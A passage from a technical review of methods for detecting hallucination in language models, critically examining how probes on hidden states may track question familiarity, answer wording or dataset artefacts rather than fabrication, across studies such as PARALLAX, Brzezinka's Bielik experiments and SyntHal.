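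On TyDiQA-GP the two scores are about the same. Each prompt includes a passage containing the answer, so a detector can in effect check the answer against the passage, as O'Neill and colleagues' observer did. TruthfulQA is therefore the only set in the table that tests answers from memory, but it is awkward for studying confabulation because many of its wrong answers are probably misconceptions the model has stored rather than answers it made up.

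Sharma and colleagues also showed how much depends on the way researchers divide the answers between training and testing. In a question-level split, all ten answers to a question go to the same side. In an answer-level split, which the released code for HARP uses, each answer goes to either side at random. With three quarters of the answers in training, the chance that a question appears on both sides is

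1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

When answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, a detector can learn which questions the model usually gets wrong and recognise them in the test. For Qwen on NQ-Open, a dataset of real search queries, HARP had a pooled AUROC of 0.677 with the question-level split and 0.810 with the answer-level split. LOTUS rose from 0.793 to 0.911. The gains on the other datasets were smaller but always positive. The training and test sets are nearly the same size under both splits, so a reader can't tell from their sizes which split a study used.

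### What the answer's own words reveal

Answers to the same question still differ in length, phrasing, detail and the names they mention, and any of these can correlate with the label. For example, wrong answers about a person's birthplace may name bigger cities. A probe could then rank the answers by how familiar the city is, even though the person's familiarity is the same for every answer.

Such differences can easily affect a score, as the measures of certainty in Zhou and colleagues' study show. Digits, symbols and punctuation had higher average certainty than ordinary words in all five models, and the later pieces of a word had higher certainty than its first piece. An answer's average certainty therefore depends partly on how many numbers and long words it contains. Leaving out the later pieces of words didn't consistently improve the ranking in the study.

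The labels can also depend on wording. Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as right if it overlapped closely enough with the reference answer or a similarity model rated the two as close in meaning. A correct answer in an unusual form can fail both tests and be labelled wrong, and a detector that learned to recognise unusual forms would then be scored as correctly predicting an error.

One of their side experiments indicates roughly how well a classifier can do from the answer's words alone. They summarised a single layer of Qwen's states over the answer's tokens, compressed the summary to 64 numbers and fitted a logistic regression, which is much closer to an ordinary linear probe than LOTUS is. At the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a fixed vector for each token, this classifier reached a pooled AUROC of 0.823 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.879 at the best layer.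 On TyDiQA-GP, it reached between 0.765 and 0.773 at the embedding layer, depending on the summary, compared with 0.890 at the best layer.

At the embedding layer, the model hasn't yet combined any tokens or retrieved anything, so the classifier can use only the tokens in the answer. It might have learned that answers containing "no" are more often right on questions about popular myths. On TruthfulQA, the embedding-layer classifier beat guessing by 32 points, compared with 38 for the best layer. This comparison mixes phrasing with topic, because the scores are pooled across questions and an answer's words also indicate its topic. Probes on later layers may also use different clues. Researchers can run this check with little compute in any study of hidden states, and it would be more useful if they also compared answers to the same question.

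### Wrong answers written for a benchmark

Many studies take a right and a wrong answer to each question from a benchmark rather than having the model answer. They run both through the model and train the probe on the resulting states. With one answer of each kind per question, a predictor that uses only the question gets a pooled AUROC of 0.5, so this design also controls for topic and question familiarity. Aiersilan tested methods that ignore the supplied answer and measure how much the model's own answers vary. Their prompt was the same for the right and wrong answers, and they scored no more than 0.541.

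The drawback is that someone had to write the wrong answers, and they may have written them differently from the right ones. *PARALLAX* investigates this problem with 22 detection methods, 12 models and six benchmarks. It compares each method with a baseline called TxtEmb, which has no access to the model. TxtEmb counts the words in the two answers, giving rarer words more weight, and measures how similar the counts are. Despite its name, it doesn't use a neural text embedding.

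| Benchmark | TxtEmb | *PARALLAX*'s probe | One-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The scores are AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B. Both probes are logistic regressions. The one-layer probe uses the last token's state at a single layer, while *PARALLAX*'s own probe uses the differences between average states at four layers.

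On HaluEval, a benchmark with answer pairs that ChatGPT generated, word counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. *PARALLAX* concludes that a probe with a similar score may be detecting wording rather than any sign of hallucination. To test this, it reran its own probe on HaluEval with answers the model wrote itself, and the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

That drop is better evidence than the TxtEmb comparison. The published formula for TxtEmb measures the similarity between the wrong answer and the reference answer, so it gives one number per pair and requires knowing which answer is wrong. It is unclear how this ranks individual answers. *PARALLAX* also describes TxtEmb as performing at chance on benchmarks with freely generated answers, including HaluBench, but reports a result of 0.77 there. The rerun also changed more than the wording, since the model's own mistakes may be harder to detect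 than ChatGPT's for other reasons.

*PARALLAX* uses RAGTruth as a stricter test because models produced its answers by working normally from source passages. The two probes scored 0.47 and 0.46 on it. The paper states that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but its results table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Apart from those two exceptions, hidden-state probes that scored very well on HaluBench were no use on RAGTruth.

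### The near-perfect scores on HaluEval

Aiersilan's linear probes scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval's question-answering set with all three models. Aiersilan placed the benchmark's background passage before each question, so the model could compare the answer with the passage, and the probes could have detected mismatches between them. That would be useful, but it isn't detecting confabulation from memory. The probes could instead have detected ChatGPT's way of writing wrong answers. O'Neill and colleagues had a similar worry, that sentences with inserted errors share patterns of their own.

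A much simpler measurement in the same study points towards surface clues. Aiersilan computed how widely the answer's last token spread its attention over the earlier text in the model's first block. This number separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs from 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first block does very little processing of meaning, and attention tends to spread more widely over longer text, so differences in length or vocabulary could have the same effect. On TruthfulQA, which has no passages, the best of three blocks reached AUROCs of only 0.489 to 0.603.

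The one-layer probe in *PARALLAX* scored 0.54 on HaluEval, which is hard to reconcile with Aiersilan's 0.997 for nearly the same kind of probe. Aiersilan used smaller models, included the passage and reported the best layer, but it isn't obvious that these differences explain so large a gap. If wording were as easy to detect from the hidden states as TxtEmb's score suggests, the probe in *PARALLAX* should have detected it too. Until someone runs both set-ups on the same data, the safest conclusion is that a HaluEval score near 1 could come from a probe that detects wording, passage support or both, and that it can't show how well the probe would do on a model's own answers.

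### One direction, and a check on length

Lee and colleagues made the most systematic study of linear probes on supplied answers. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues, and gave the probes the model's state at the last token of each answer. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights reached an average AUROC of 0.952. Using a small neural network instead changed this by no more than 0.002 in any of the nine combinations of model and dataset. A probe whose direction was simply the difference between the average states of hallucinated and factual answers reached 0.834.

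Removing that one direction lowered the AUROC to chance, but He and colleagues' argument implies that this would happen even if the two groups differed only in style.

Lee and colleagues considered whether the direction might reflect length or style. Length alone can't explain the AUROC of 0.952. The number of words in the answer, used as the only predictor, gave AUROCs of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on the dialogues from HaluEval and 0.511 on FaithDial, the other dialogue set. Using regression to remove the effect of length from the hidden states changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003.

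It is only one of the possible clues, though, and the easiest to measure. Lee and colleagues didn't report how well a classifier would do using only the answers' words, which would be a much harder baseline to beat. Their other arguments are weaker. They point out that shuffled labels gave chance scores, but a full shuffle also breaks the link between the labels and style. The result also held in all three models, which could be because they represent hallucination in a common way or because they all read text with the same stylistic difference.

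In a small experiment reported in the paper's limitations section, Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write its own answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions. Of these answers, 447 were factual and 370 were hallucinated. The direction computed from supplied answers ranked the model's own answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.477. The same kind of direction had reached 0.815 on supplied TruthfulQA answers, though with the base version of the model. A direction computed from the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the supplied one, with a cosine of −0.095. Lee and colleagues accept that their results don't carry over to answers that a model generates.

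This failure could mean that the original direction detected how the benchmark's wrong answers were worded, but a genuine truth direction could fail in the same way. If it detects conflict with facts the model has stored, it will find no conflict when the model answers wrongly because it has stored no better answer or has stored the misconception. Either way, a score of 0.952 on supplied answers doesn't predict how well a probe will detect confabulation.

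### Directions that differ between datasets

If probes detected one general sign of hallucination, probes trained on different datasets should have roughly the same direction. Lee and colleagues found little similarity, with cosines between 0.08 and 0.15. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine can exaggerate how different two probes are, but Lee and colleagues' probes also performed badly on new datasets. Even after being adapted with 500 examples from the new dataset, probes on Mistral-7B had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

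They suggest that different datasets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction. They split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found that the halves' directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.85, which they argue an artefact of the dataset would not explain. But both halves share the benchmark's conventions for writing right and wrong answers, so a stylistic artefact would also make their directions agree with each other and disagree with those from other datasets. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need wrong answers of one type written by several groups, or answers of several types written by one group.

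Probes were already known to transfer poorly. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues reported that probes detected errors best at the exact answer tokens, the ones that name the answer, such as "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland." Probing there also removes a few clues, because the probe can't use anything the model writes afterwards, including how long it goes on. It can still use the name and the words before it. Even at these tokens, their detectors mostly failed on datasets unlike their training data.

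Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, were more optimistic about transfer. (*PARALLAX* also uses the name DRIFT, for an unrelated probe.) They trained a detector, a small transformer, to predict from the middle-layer states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether the model's answer was right. They used four question sets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions (questions about people, places and other entities) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). They kept the layer fixed, trained the detector on one set and tested it on another. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only the states from the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used those from the answer. They infer that the detector had learned features that don't depend on the dataset.

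Those may still be features of the question. The table compares the two versions of the detector on Qwen, here trained and tested on the same set, using the best layer for each.

| Question set | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.873 | 0.940 |
| NQ-Open | 0.833 | 0.884 |
| WebQuestions | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.822 | 0.871 |

Most of the detector's success could be achieved before the model began its answer. Three of the four sets consist of short questions with factual answers, so a detector that recognised obscure names could transfer between them without detecting anything about the answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction also transferred to people and cities, and it too may have measured familiarity. Bhatnagar and colleagues didn't compare their detector with a predictor that had no access to the model. They also generated only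 one answer per question, so a within-question AUROC can't be calculated from their data.

Adding the answer raised the AUROC by 4 to 7 points. The gain could come from signs of fabrication, the answer's wording or both. On MMLU-Pro, where answers contain several steps of reasoning, the score rose steadily, by 4.9 points in all, as the detector received more of the answer. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that information about a particular answer accumulates towards the end.

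*DRIFT* therefore shows that a detector can transfer better than Orgad and colleagues' results suggested, at least between similar question sets. The two results don't really conflict, because probes that depend on the question can transfer wherever the same kinds of question are hard, while probes that depend on the answer face wording and sources of wrong answers that vary between datasets. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe their detector as measuring uncertainty, and say it can't detect mistakes in reasoning or errors that the model learned from false training data.

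### An error in the text and an error to come

A probe can also detect an error in its input very well and still fail to predict the model's own mistakes. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) showed this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* with arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. For each of 500 problems, they wrote correct working and up to three versions with an error in one step. The error might be a result that was off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit, or it might be adding instead of multiplying. The correct and incorrect versions had the same question and structure, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting harder problems.

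Goel and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell the two versions apart, using five Qwen and Llama variants. Its AUROC was above 0.98 in all five and reached 0.997 on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the numbers in the two versions necessarily differed, they also tested the probe on kinds of error absent from its training data. They report that it still detected these errors, which makes it less likely that the probe had only learned what each kind of error looks like.

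The model sometimes recovered from the false step and gave the right final answer. Goel and colleagues then tested whether the same probe could predict when this would happen. Among the versions with an error, the probe's score was close to chance in every model. They conclude that the model has encoded the error but doesn't use that information when it answers.

The probe may have failed the second test simply because it detects errors. Every case in that test contained an error, so even a perfect error detector would give them all a high score and have no basis for ranking them. The failure doesn't show that the hidden states lack information about the coming answer, because Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect the false step, not to predict the outcome. A probe trained to predict failure might find a different direction. But the experiment does show that an AUROC of 0.997 on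 the first task is not evidence of success on the second.

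## Contrasts of famous, obscure and invented names

Comparing answers to the same question holds the name constant, so it can't show how a probe responds to familiarity. In other experiments, researchers keep the wording of the question fixed and change only the name, from a famous one to an obscure or invented one. A probe that separates these groups of names might be detecting that a name is unfamiliar, that the model has stored nothing about it, or just that it looks odd.

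### Four Polish models and 504 names

The most detailed of these experiments is in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a July 2026 preprint by Grzegorz Brzezinka. It covers four models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters from Bielik, a family of Polish language models. For each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka chose 42 famous names and 42 obscure but real ones, and invented another 42. The famous athletes include the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented names follow Polish patterns, in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". Each question about a person had the form "Kim jest ...?" ("Who is ...?"), followed by an instruction to answer in one sentence.

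Brzezinka took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The groups were slightly easier to separate at the end of the name, a few tokens earlier, but a rare string of letters could affect the state there whether or not the model had stored anything about the person. At the end of the prompt, a linear probe separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every domain and model.

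Much simpler scores came close. One of them, the inverse participation ratio (IPR), measures how concentrated the activity in a layer is. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ² and IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

The ratio is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 1/n if n neurons share it equally. Brzezinka expected the retrieval of stored knowledge to concentrate activity in fewer neurons. The better of this ratio and a related entropy measure separated famous from invented names with scores of 0.95 to 1.00. Neither measure is trained, so they can't overfit the names, although Brzezinka used the labels to choose the best layer. The scores count separation in either direction, so they don't confirm that famous names always produce more concentrated activity.

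### How much of this is spelling?

The obscure real names test whether the probe was only detecting the odd spelling of the invented ones. The table gives AUROCs for athletes, with a baseline that uses only the number of tokens in the name. The two smaller models share one tokenizer, and the two larger models share another.

| Contrast | Linear probe | Token count, smaller models | Token count, larger models |
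|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.990 to 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.612 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.694 | 0.518 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.819 to 0.913 | 0.515 | 0.638 |

The probe separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly, even though both groups have real Polish names. Brzezinka reports AUROCs from 0.96 to 1.00 for famous versus obscure names across the four domains. Odd spelling therefore can't be the main reason that famous names stand out. Length can't be the main reason either, at least in the larger models, where token count was barely better than guessing. Token count also depends partly on how common a name is, because tokenizers tend to give frequent strings their own tokens. Some major cities had single-token names, and no invented name could match that token count.

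The last row is harder to interpret. If obscure and invented athletes were equally unfamiliar to the model, a probe that detected only familiarity would score 0.5. The scores of 0.82 to 0.91 mean that the hidden states also hold some trace of the form of an invented name, or that the obscure athletes were slightly familiar. A contrast between real and invented names therefore mixes familiarity with something else, though these scores don't show that the probe for famous names uses the same trace, because each contrast had its own probe.

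Within each domain, the questions were worded the same way for all three groups, so the wording couldn't separate them. Wording is a problem when comparing people with cities, because questions about cities began with "Czym jest" ("What is") instead of "Kim jest" ("Who is"). Probes trained on one kind of person worked on the other kinds, with AUROCs from 0.985 to 0.998, but a probe trained on cities scored only 0.637 on athletes in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.652 on musicians in the largest model.

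To test whether the wording was responsible, Brzezinka asked about cities and writers again with a question that suits both, "Co wiesz o ...?" ("What do you know about ...?"). Probes trained on writers then scored at least 0.999 on cities in every model, and Brzezinka concludes that the template caused the drop in transfer to cities. But probes trained on cities still scored only 0.825 and 0.816 on writers in the two largest models, and the worst of the original results also came from probes trained on cities. The template therefore explains only part of the failure. A probe that separates Warsaw from an invented town can apparently rely on something that doesn't carry over to people.

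### Famous athletes, invented achievements

For athletes, Brzezinka also tested whether the models could answer the question. Each model answered it five times for each athlete, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers about famous athletes. Brzezinka counted an athlete as fully correct only if all five answers passed.

| Model | Probe, famous and invented | Fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, lenient grading |
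|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

A probe on the smallest model's hidden states separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, even though the model failed the strict test on every famous athlete. Correctness therefore can't explain the separation. The strict counts exaggerate the failures, because the models had to stop after 64 tokens and unreadable verdicts counted against them. But the smallest model still got only six athletes right under the lenient rules, which allowed omissions and cut-off sentences. Small models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

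The same detail makes it hard to tell familiarity with a name from knowledge of the answer. A model that describes Lewandowski as a footballer has stored at least part of the answer to "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" The question is so broad that a model that recognises the name can usually say something true. A narrower question, such as where an obscure teammate was born, could separate the two.

Brzezinka then tried to predict which famous athletes the models would get wrong. Four models and three pass marks (five, four or three correct answers out of five) gave twelve tests, eight of which had at least eight athletes the model got right and eight it got wrong. In those eight tests, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.584 to 0.929, and in three it was no better than the threshold from a single shuffle of the labels. For the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the pass mark from five correct answers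 to four raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.897, so the score is mostly noise. The best result, 0.929 for the largest model, came from only nine athletes the model got wrong and 33 it got right, and those nine may simply have been the least famous.

Semantic entropy appeared to predict errors better. Calculating it involves sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. With five answers, the entropy is 0 if all agree and log 5, or about 1.61, if all differ. In the largest model, semantic entropy averaged 0.26 for famous athletes, 1.29 for obscure ones and 0.97 for invented ones. It separated famous from invented athletes less well than the probe did, scoring 0.71 to 0.83, but it scored 0.78 to 0.87 for predicting correctness in the three larger models. Brzezinka takes this as evidence that it detects something the measures of concentrated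 activity miss.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the correctness scores for semantic entropy cover all 126 athletes, while those for the probe cover only the 42 famous ones. Suppose that all 84 obscure and invented athletes count as wrong. The largest model then has 19 right cases and 107 wrong ones, 23 of which are famous. A score that perfectly separated famous athletes from the rest, and carried no other information, would have an AUROC of

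(84 + 23/2) / 107 ≈ 0.89

This is slightly higher than the 0.872 for semantic entropy. The same calculation gives 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model, where semantic entropy scored 0.829, and 0.84 for the 4.5-billion-parameter model, where it scored 0.776. Familiarity alone could therefore produce scores this high, and the data don't show that semantic entropy predicts errors about famous athletes better than the probe does.

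Each contrast between groups uses 84 names, so Brzezinka advises against interpreting differences of less than about 0.05 between models. Claude models did all the grading, so a shared gap in their knowledge of Polish sport would affect every count. A manual check of 615 lenient verdicts found only two anomalies, but the rise in correct answers still depends on one family of judges. The correctness results cover only athletes, whereas the familiarity results hold in all four domains.

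### Familiarity as a matter of degree

Brzezinka put the same questions to two models from Google's Gemma 4 family, which doesn't specialise in Polish. Polish models alone can't show whether the signal depends on what a model has seen in training, and a contrast between Lewandowski and an invented footballer can't show whether familiarity varies by degree. In the Gemma models, the measures of concentrated activity separated famous from invented cities and writers about as well as before, with scores of 0.92 to 1.00. Scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.87 for athletes and musicians, whose fame was more local. The signal was therefore weaker where the famous names were less likely to be familiar to the model.

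Brzezinka's July 2026 follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tests this on a larger scale, with 1,200 real names, sorted by Polish Wikipedia page views into ten equal groups per domain, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained probes to separate the three most viewed groups from the invented names, then checked whether their scores rose with page views across all the real names. The study covers twelve models from four families: Bielik, Gemma 4, Qwen3, and PLLuM, which consists of foreign models that its developers trained further on Polish text.

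In the Polish-adapted families, the rank correlation between score and page views was between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, it was at most 0.11, even in the largest models. Further training on Polish text seems to explain the difference. The correlation was 0.102 for a Mistral model and 0.277 for the PLLuM model based on it. For a Llama model, it rose from 0.193 to 0.359 after such training. So familiarity is graded, at least in models trained on enough text about the people. The correlations are modest, but page views are a rough measure of familiarity.

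The probes for Gemma 4 and Qwen3 separated real from invented names fairly well. On 240 real and 80 invented names held out from the probes' training, the AUROC was 0.871 for the largest Gemma model and 0.859 for the largest Qwen model, compared with 0.934 for the largest Bielik model. A classifier that used only short sequences of letters in the names reached 0.786. Spelling may account for much of the Gemma and Qwen results, because their probe scores hardly depended on whether a real person was famous or obscure. The comparison of famous and obscure athletes in Bielik provides evidence against this explanation, but that evidence doesn't automatically apply to other models.

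Correctness also rose with popularity. The largest Bielik model answered correctly 6% of the time in the least viewed group and 68% of the time in the most viewed. The largest Qwen model reached only 16% in the most viewed group. The probe that Brzezinka trained on real and invented names predicted Bielik's errors about real ones with an AUROC of 0.764, and its score still helped predict them after adjusting for page views and domain. But this test covers the whole range of popularity, so it provides little evidence about errors among similarly famous names, which were hard to predict in the first study.

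Brzezinka also tested whether the probes work across languages. Probes trained on "Kim jest ...?" questions kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC on "Who is ...?" questions about the same names, and the same was true in reverse, so they did not depend on the wording of the question. When the test names were also new to the probe, Bielik's probes kept 98% to 100%, but those for the two Gemma models kept only 74% to 93%. The Gemma probes had apparently learned something specific to the names in their training set. The names kept their Polish form in both languages, so the experiment does not rule out that even Bielik's probes relied on spelling.

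### Refusing or inventing

A model that detects an unfamiliar name could refuse to answer, but the Bielik models almost never did. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged answer. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals. However, under the same instruction, the larger Gemma model refused all five times it was asked about 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and seven of the famous ones. Those seven were mostly the famous athletes with the lowest familiarity scores.

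In the follow-up, Brzezinka changed this behaviour by shifting the model's hidden states along a familiarity direction, which was the average state for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Shifting towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting the other way cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals but often garbled the text, so they are a weak control. The result agrees with earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who altered refusals with directions for known and unknown entities.

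This shows that a direction correlated with familiarity can affect whether the model refuses, but not that the model normally uses it that way. Brzezinka added the direction at every position while the model wrote its answer, not just at the position where the probe takes its hidden state. Refusal also depends on the subject matter. On the larger dataset, Gemma refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. The largest Bielik, Qwen and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers, none of them refusals. If a model never refuses, nearly every question about an invented person leads to a fabrication, so a probe for unfamiliar names and a probe for fabrication will agree on these questions.

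### Equally unfamiliar, unequally fabricated

The two kinds of probe should disagree when a model invents answers to some questions about unfamiliar subjects and declines to answer others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour with SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about made-up subjects. It covers 15 relations, such as a person's father, a company's chief executive or a star's constellation, with 200 subjects for each. Since the subjects don't exist, Lu and colleagues counted any specific answer as a hallucination, such as placing the star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

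They suspected that some relations make it easier to produce a plausible answer. For each relation, they took real examples and fitted one linear map from the hidden state s of the subject (say, a real star) to the hidden state o of the answer (its constellation):

ô = Ws + b

They then measured how much closer in direction the prediction ô was to o than s had been, on real examples they had held out:

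linearity = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

In two examples, linearity was 0.92 for constellations but 0.62 for chief executives. If a single map takes almost any star to the region where constellations lie, it may do the same for an invented star. No such shortcut exists for chief executives, so the model may be more likely to respond that it lacks the answer.

In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rate of invented answers rose with linearity across the 15 relations, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The explanation remains uncertain, because relations with few possible answers, such as the continent of a landmark, may be both easier to fit with a linear map and easier to guess. When Lu and colleagues adjusted for the effective number of answers, the link with linearity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.088), though it held after their other adjustments. The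 relations also involved different kinds of invented subject, and an invented superhero may not be as unfamiliar as an invented company. This difference is less of a concern because the correlation was still 0.67 to 0.70 after adjusting for ratings of how real, fictional or name-like the subjects seemed.

The instructions provide even clearer evidence that fabrication can vary while familiarity stays the same, because Lu and colleagues asked about the same names under each instruction. The table shows the average share of questions that a model answered instead of refusing.

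| Instruction | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a single short phrase | 63.5% | 20.5% | 48.0% | 87.1% |
| None | 37.8% | 0.1% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Answer only if you know | 0% | 0.03% | 3.9% | 0% |

Qwen went from inventing 87% of its answers to inventing none, although the names were just as unfamiliar. A probe that detected only unfamiliar names would give much the same score under all three instructions, whereas a fabrication probe's score should change. Lu and colleagues didn't train probes, so this test remains to be done.

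When models answered questions about real subjects, they were more accurate on the more linear relations. The relations on which models most readily fabricate answers about unknown subjects therefore tend to be the ones on which they are most accurate about known subjects. If a probe trained on real subjects learned to score answers about a star's constellation as reliable, it would perform worst on invented stars.

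One result from Brzezinka's follow-up suggests that hidden states do distinguish fabrication from refusal when all the names are unfamiliar. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score hardly predicted which ones Gemma would refuse to describe, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Probes on later layers predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, before the model began its answer. Brzezinka interprets this as a separate refusal signal that arises after familiarity. The probes couldn't have scored so high from familiarity alone, but they may only have detected that the model was about to begin a refusal, because the last layers prepare the first token of the answer.

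### Fabricated names in long answers

The unfamiliar names discussed so far were in the question, but in a long answer the model introduces names itself, and a fabricated court case or citation can appear in an otherwise accurate paragraph. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to flag fabricated names as the model writes them. They asked models for detailed answers on many topics, including biographies, legal cases and scientific citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, places and citations in each answer and searched the web for evidence. The probe scores every token, and a name's score is the highest among its tokens.

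The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the best uncertainty measure tested, such as the entropy of the model's next-token predictions or semantic entropy.

| Test set | Probe, Llama 8B | Uncertainty, Llama 8B | Probe, Llama 70B | Uncertainty, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| Long medical answers | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
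| TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The probes did much better than uncertainty measures on long answers, including medical ones, which were not in their training data. Since the test compares fabricated entities only with supported ones, a probe can't succeed by recognising that a token belongs to a name. But it could rely on the kind of entity if, for example, models fabricate citations more often than countries.

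The probe could also respond to unfamiliar names, and the labels make this more likely. Claude labelled each entity as "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated, so a real person with little trace on the web could get the same label as an invented one. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, and in a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If those false alarms fell mostly on obscure names, the probe would have learned to treat obscurity as a sign of fabrication.

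Results across models are also consistent with probes detecting familiarity. In this experiment, Obeso and colleagues used a stronger kind of probe that also makes small trained adjustments to the model. When a probe on one model scored text written by another, its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Like Han and colleagues' observers, these probes had no access to the model that wrote the text, but they could still detect unfamiliar names. All the probes did better on text from smaller models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models may state true facts that a smaller detector has not learned. A detector that relies on familiarity would be expected to mark such facts as errors.

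A probe that detected only familiarity could miss the many errors that combine familiar names wrongly. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that when both names are real and only the relation between them is false, there may be no single fabricated entity to flag. In such cases, their labels sometimes covered a longer phrase, so the training data weren't limited to invented names. A direct test would compare fabricated names with equally obscure real ones, then compare true and false statements about the same familiar people.

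The MATH results are Obeso and colleagues' best evidence that their probes detect more than features of names, since errors in mathematics needn't involve any names. The probes had no mathematics in their training data, yet they separated right from wrong solutions with scores of 0.845 and 0.864. Obeso and colleagues applied their probes throughout the solution, where signs of a mistake could appear. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not, and their trivia direction mostly failed on school word problems.

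Still, the transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the probes detect errors themselves. On the smaller model, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe, so general uncertainty about a hard problem could produce a score of this size. The scoring rule may also have helped, because Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more chances to include a high score. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions and lead to more mistakes, so length alone might predict some of the errors. Comparing right and wrong solutions of similar length to the same problem would control for both difficulty and length.

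## Wrong answers about familiar subjects

A probe that detects truth should flag the false statement "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", but one that detects familiarity should not, because Obama and Chicago are both famous. Errors like this distinguish the two kinds of probe, which give the same result on most questions about famous and invented people.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

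Cheang and colleagues trace the Chicago error to how often "Obama" and "Chicago" appear together in training text. The same association can lead a model to complete one sentence about Obama correctly and another wrongly. (Their example of a correct completion is that he studied in Chicago, but he actually taught there.) If both completions come from the same process, a probe may barely distinguish between them.

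The Obama sentence is only an illustration. The experiment used prompts based on facts about people from Wikidata, a public database. They covered four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. A typical prompt was "The name of the father of [subject] is". The prompts excluded relations such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from a name. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B each completed 12,293 prompts, and an automatic check marked the completions right or wrong.

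The next step was to measure how much each answer depended on the person named. A model uses attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the tokens of the name and compared the model's output probabilities before (P) and after (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

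The sums run over all possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 if blocking the name doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities overlap less. Cheang and colleagues classed a wrong answer as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,506 | 3,354 |
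| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors, and they were mostly about popular people. But even in the most popular of the three groups, 34% of answers were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were unassociated errors.

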